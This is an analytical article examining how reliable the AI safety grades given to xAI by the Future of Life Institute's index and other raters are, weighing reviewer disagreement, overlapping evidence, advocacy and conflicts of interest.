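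By contrast, xAI has done little of what only the raters wanted. No law requires it to publish its whistleblowing policy or build a safety team of a particular size, and it has apparently done neither. The main exception was the index survey, which xAI answered voluntarily for three editions but has since stopped answering.

SB 53 may have pushed xAI away from one of the panel's recommendations. As Drew noted, the law requires the biggest AI developers to follow their own safety policies. Raters give more credit for precise promises, but under this law a regulator can also more easily show that a company has broken them. xAI had apparently already broken its framework once. It kept its two numerical thresholds when the law took effect and dropped them six months later. It hasn't explained why. It may have thought the tests were out of date, but a company's lawyers would have had good reason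 to prefer the vaguer version.

The grades may still have had an indirect effect. The people who write laws and codes read the same research as the raters, and public report cards may have helped persuade them that voluntary promises weren't working. Grades could also have helped xAI staff who wanted to publish more. These effects would be hard to see from outside, and there is no direct evidence of them at xAI.

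### Google's whistleblowing policy

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the index changes companies' behavior. In December 2025 he told Kulp that the industry had begun to take it more seriously, and he cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of improvement. Google DeepMind first answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. By July 2026 the institute counted it among the companies that had shared details of their policies through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

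The index probably deserves credit for Google's disclosure of policy details, since the institute used its survey to ask for information that no law required Google to give it. But there's no evidence that the index led Google to improve the policy, and Google still hadn't published a full whistleblowing policy by July 2026. The reviewers also thought that Google DeepMind's conduct didn't match what it had disclosed, and cited complaints of retaliation and employees' dissent over military contracts.

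xAI met Tegmark's standard for success before Google did, by describing its whistleblowing policy to the institute one edition earlier, but it then stopped answering. Answering the institute is voluntary, whereas California law requires xAI to keep publishing its framework.

In July 2026 Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them had taken part, compared with almost none at the start, and said, "It shows that they care." But the share taking part had fallen since December, because the same number of companies answered and the index covered one more company.

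## How far can the grades be trusted?

The grades are good evidence that xAI publishes and promises less about safety than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are weaker evidence of what xAI does in private, and too imprecise to show whether xAI deserved a D- or an F.

### Secrecy and carelessness

Raters work mostly from public documents, so a company that is careful in private can get the same grade as one that isn't careful at all. This could have hurt xAI's grades more in some domains than in others.

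| Domain | xAI's grade, July 2026 | Could good but unpublished practices explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | Partly. xAI may have run tests that it didn't report |
| Current harms | F | No. Outsiders can test Grok themselves, and journalists reported the misuse of its image tools |
| Safety frameworks | D | No. The panel grades what a company has publicly committed to do |
| Existential safety | F | Partly. xAI could monitor its models privately, but the domain also covers published research and support for outside researchers |
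| Governance and accountability | F | Partly. xAI's whistleblowing policy is private |
| Information sharing | D | No. This domain measures openness itself |

If xAI had excellent unpublished practices in risk assessment and governance, and publishing them had earned it a C- in both, its overall score in July 2026 would have risen from 0.65 to between 0.93 and 1.10. That would have been a D- or a D, enough to move xAI from seventh place to fifth, still well behind Meta's 1.32.

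In 2024, xAI told the institute that it wasn't testing its models for early signs of catastrophic capabilities, because they weren't "frontier." Secrecy therefore can't explain the 0 it got for risk assessment that year. The 0 in July 2025 is less clear-cut, because xAI may have tested Grok 3 without reporting it, though nobody at the company is known to have said so.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI acknowledge that a company with strong private practices could score below one with weaker practices and better documents. But they chose criteria that they think companies should document publicly, for the good reason that outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they haven't seen. On this view, xAI's silence about its security measures was a failing however good the measures were.

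Missing information can also help a company. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute again described xAI as a registered public benefit corporation, more than a year after xAI dropped that status. xAI got its best governance score in that edition, but the reviewers noted that xAI hadn't shown how its legal structure made it safer, so the mistake probably didn't raise that score much.

### How much do the reviewers agree?

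The Future of Life Institute publishes the panel's average scores but not how much the reviewers' grades varied. With so few reviewers, though, readers can sometimes work out the individual grades from the average.

In 2024 xAI, Meta and Zhipu AI had no published safety framework, and the panel gave each of them 0.35 in the safety framework domain. According to the Future of Life Institute, each domain was graded by at least four of the seven reviewers. With that many graders, an average of 0.35 is only possible if half gave xAI an F (0) and half a D- (0.7).

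The graders disagreed about what grade xAI deserved for having no framework. Some may have given it credit for signing the Seoul commitments. If all of them had given it an F for this, its overall score would have been 0.69 instead of 0.75, and its overall grade would have been an F instead of a D-.

In 2026, the reviewers still disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. When they graded governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud hadn't published safety frameworks but got a D- in that category, partly because they had dedicated safety teams. xAI had published a framework and got a D, only one step higher. A reviewer who cared mainly about written commitments would probably have put xAI further ahead.

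The reviewers' freedom to choose their own weights matters a lot for xAI because its framework is so uneven. One reviewer in July 2025 gave extra weight to risk treatment and governance, reasoning that if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot." SaferAI's scores from December 2025 show how much difference this could make:

- If only risk identification and risk analysis counted, xAI would average 21.5 percent and tie with Google DeepMind for fourth place among the twelve companies.
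- If only risk treatment and governance counted, xAI would average 10.5 percent and come tenth.

Both sets of weights are defensible. SaferAI counted all four headings equally, which put xAI in a tie for eighth. The institute deliberately lets experts concentrate on what they think matters most, and acknowledges that this makes the grades less consistent.

SaferAI's scoring is easier to check but still subjective. Stelling and colleagues say that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 percent or 50 percent. They discussed their scores until the remaining disagreements were "minimal." That makes the final scores more consistent, but in describing their method they give no figure for how far apart they were at first.

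Differences in graders' judgment could easily explain xAI's place relative to the median in SaferAI's ratings, but not its distance from the leaders. If SaferAI's 65 criteria counted equally, raising one of them from 25 to 50 percent would add about 0.4 points to a company's overall score. Five or six such changes would lift xAI from 16 percent to the median of 18, but it would take nearly fifty to reach Anthropic's 34 percent.

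AI Lab Watch was one person's work, so there is no agreement to measure.

### How many separate judgments are there?

Four groups have given xAI low scores, but they have borrowed from one another. The AI Safety Index has borrowed the most:

- In July 2025 the institute took its whole analysis of companies' safety frameworks from SaferAI. The panel then gave its own grades, and the institute attributed the differences from SaferAI's results to the panel's weights.
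- By July 2026 it was taking only SaferAI's indicators and evidence.
- It extended AI Lab Watch's list of safety research with newer papers and companies that Stein-Perlman hadn't covered.
- The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who want to report AI risks, helped it to study companies' whistleblowing policies.
- For current harms, it used benchmarks from Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and the researchers behind TrustLLM, a test of how trustworthy models are.

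SaferAI has also taken evidence from another rater. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the fact that Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

SaferAI's influence on the index does not explain xAI's low grades. The safety frameworks domain, which overlaps with SaferAI, slightly raised xAI's overall score in each edition. Without that domain, the score would have been 1.18 instead of 1.23 in July 2025, 1.11 instead of 1.17 that December, and between 0.51 and 0.59 instead of 0.65 in July 2026. xAI's letter grade would have been the same each time.

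AI Lab Watch's list can't have affected xAI's grade much either. It covers one of the four existential safety indicators, and xAI has published so little safety research that any reasonable list would look similar.

Stanford's transparency index is the most independent of the four. The institute used it as an indicator in 2024, but Stanford hadn't yet scored xAI, so xAI's low grade that year can't have come from the index. When Stanford later scored xAI, its researchers searched for information about Grok 3 themselves.

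Even raters who work separately read the same few documents, because xAI has published one safety framework at a time and a short series of model cards. An omission in any of them can lower several scores at once. The benchmarks that were part of the evidence for xAI's F in the current harms domain are less vulnerable to this problem, because researchers can run them on Grok without xAI's cooperation.

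The four scorecards overlap, so they amount to perhaps two or three independent judgments. They agree that xAI is far behind the leaders, and the overlaps are too small to explain that agreement. They give less support to any exact rank.

### The institute's campaigning

The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group as well as a rater. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that governments should regulate AI companies like every other industry, and warns about the race to build superintelligence. An organization with these views has a reason to want companies to look unsafe, since bad grades strengthen the case for regulation. The institute also chooses the companies, the indicators and the reviewers. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

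One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Critics could fairly object that this measures agreement with the institute rather than safety, since a company can manage its risks well and still oppose a ban.

The indicator probably hasn't lowered xAI's grade much. It is one of ten in information sharing, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, moving from an F to an A on the statement would add about 0.07 overall. Since xAI missed a D- by only 0.05, that could raise its grade. But the indicator was already in the index in December 2025, when xAI got a D, so it can't explain the fall to an F. It also counts against every company trying to build superintelligence, so it has little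 effect on their ranking.

The institute's views on policy have helped xAI more than they have hurt it. Musk's support for the California safety bill SB 1047 earned the company credit in the first two editions. The July 2026 reviewers were less generous, describing xAI as largely silent on policy apart from that support and seeing a gap between what Musk said and what the company did.

The institute's advocacy most plausibly affects the general level of the grades. People who worry a lot about AI are likely to set high standards, and no company has scored above a C+. A more lenient panel might have given xAI a C, but it would presumably have raised the other companies' grades too.

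### Musk's ties to the institute

Musk was one of the Future of Life Institute's most important early donors. In January 2015 CSER, a Cambridge University research center that Musk also advised, announced that he had given $10 million for research on safe AI (CSER 2015). The institute ran the grants program.

Musk kept a connection to the institute for years afterward. In *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, Hendrix (2023) described it as "funded and advised by Elon Musk." Two days later, Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was its primary donor, but soon corrected "primary" to "major" (Coulter, 2023, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Musk had just signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and xAI was a few weeks old.

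The institute no longer seems to depend on Musk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift provides it with an endowment. The institute says it accepts no money from companies trying to build AI as capable as people, and gives "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as an example. Musk's 2015 gift would have covered less than a quarter of the $46 million it spent in 2025. The institute's *Our people* page doesn't include Musk among the five directors and has no list of outside advisers, so his advisory role has apparently ended, though it isn't clear when.

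If these ties affected xAI's grade, the obvious effect would be leniency toward an old supporter, though the institute could also have been harder on xAI to prove its independence. Neither effect is easy to see in the results. The reviewers assign the grades themselves, and they failed xAI while giving Anthropic, which has no such history with the institute, the highest score every time.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has served on the panel for all four editions, testified for Musk in May 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026), and he charged $5,000 an hour, SecurityWeek reported. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI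 company. About a month after Russell testified, he and the other reviewers received the evidence on both OpenAI and xAI.

The institute says it chose panelists without conflicts of interest, but the July 2026 edition left the case out of Russell's biography. The institute should have included it, even if it was confident that he would be fair. There is no evidence that his work on the case influenced his grades. His warning in court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI threatens humanity is hard to read as a defense of xAI.

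The possible effect is also limited. If four people graded every domain, Russell was always one of them, and he always gave xAI a full letter more than it deserved, he would have added 0.25 to its overall score. Without that, xAI would have scored 0.40, still an F, and finished eighth instead of seventh. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether he graded xAI differently from his colleagues.

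### Other people with more than one role

Dan Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety while directing the Center for AI Safety. He was still with the center in July 2026, when *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the release of Grok 4.5. Since December 2025 the index has used the center's benchmarks, which cover such things as honesty under pressure and refusing harmful requests. An adviser who helps run the organization behind a test might tell a company how to prepare for it, and the center could favor tests that suit the company.

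Both would raise xAI's grade, but its current harms score fell sharply in the edition that introduced these benchmarks. The graded model changed too, so the benchmarks may still have helped a little, but it's hard to argue that they helped much.

Hendrycks also became an advisor to Scale AI, as Goldman (2024) reported that November in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. In the survey he had answered for xAI that year, the company named Scale as an outside tester. The panel still gave xAI 0 for risk assessment, so naming Scale didn't raise that grade.

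The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI are connected through Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, even in the parts of their work that don't overlap. He has been on the institute's board since it began, has donated to it and is one of SaferAI's main funders. Fortune (2020) reported that he was an early investor in DeepMind, now part of Google, which the index grades as Google DeepMind. His interests could in theory favor Google over xAI. The institute says that he is one of five directors, follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others and doesn't grade companies.

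Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework and then ranked it third of twelve. This has almost no bearing on xAI, because without G42 the median score would still be 18 percent and xAI would still be below it.

### Old evidence

An index that comes out every six or seven months will always be somewhat out of date. In July 2025 the panel graded Grok 3, and the institute warned that the grades didn't reflect Grok 4, which xAI released that month. The delay probably helped xAI, since Grok 4 had no model card and Grok praised Hitler that month. But the missing card couldn't have lowered xAI's risk assessment score, which was already 0.

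The July 2026 grades are based on Grok 4.1, a model from November 2025, and on evidence collected up to June 3. xAI had already published a model card for Grok 4.20 in April. Since then it has released a new framework and several more models, and it has reported the tests of AI research that one reviewer had found missing.

If the August card for Grok 4.6 had raised xAI's risk assessment grade from a D- to a D+, the overall score would have been between 0.70 and 0.75, a D-. But the June framework might have lowered the score again, because xAI removed the numerical thresholds and the promise to protect staff who report violations. As of December 2026, the F is therefore best read as a judgment on xAI's conduct in the first half of the year.

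### Is the index unfair to small companies?

xAI was less than two years old when the institute published the first edition in December 2024, and it had far fewer staff than Google or Meta. Large companies can afford separate teams for testing, security and policy. The institute took this seriously enough to consider a bonus of a third of a point in 2024 for companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models. It dropped the idea for the sake of simplicity and said that the ranking would have been the same either way.

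That statement limits how much the bonus could have helped xAI. Zhipu AI, the other likely beneficiary, finished 0.21 points behind OpenAI, so a bonus of a third of a point on the overall score would have changed the ranking by putting Zhipu AI ahead of OpenAI. If both xAI and Zhipu AI qualified, the bonus must have added less than 0.21 to the overall score, perhaps because it applied to only some domains. Adding that to xAI's 0.75 would have left it below 1.0, which is still a D-.

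The argument from size has since become much weaker, because xAI had grown to more than 1,200 employees by 2025 and now belongs to SpaceX. The raters also want some things that don't require a large staff, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy that already exists or naming the person who can stop a release.
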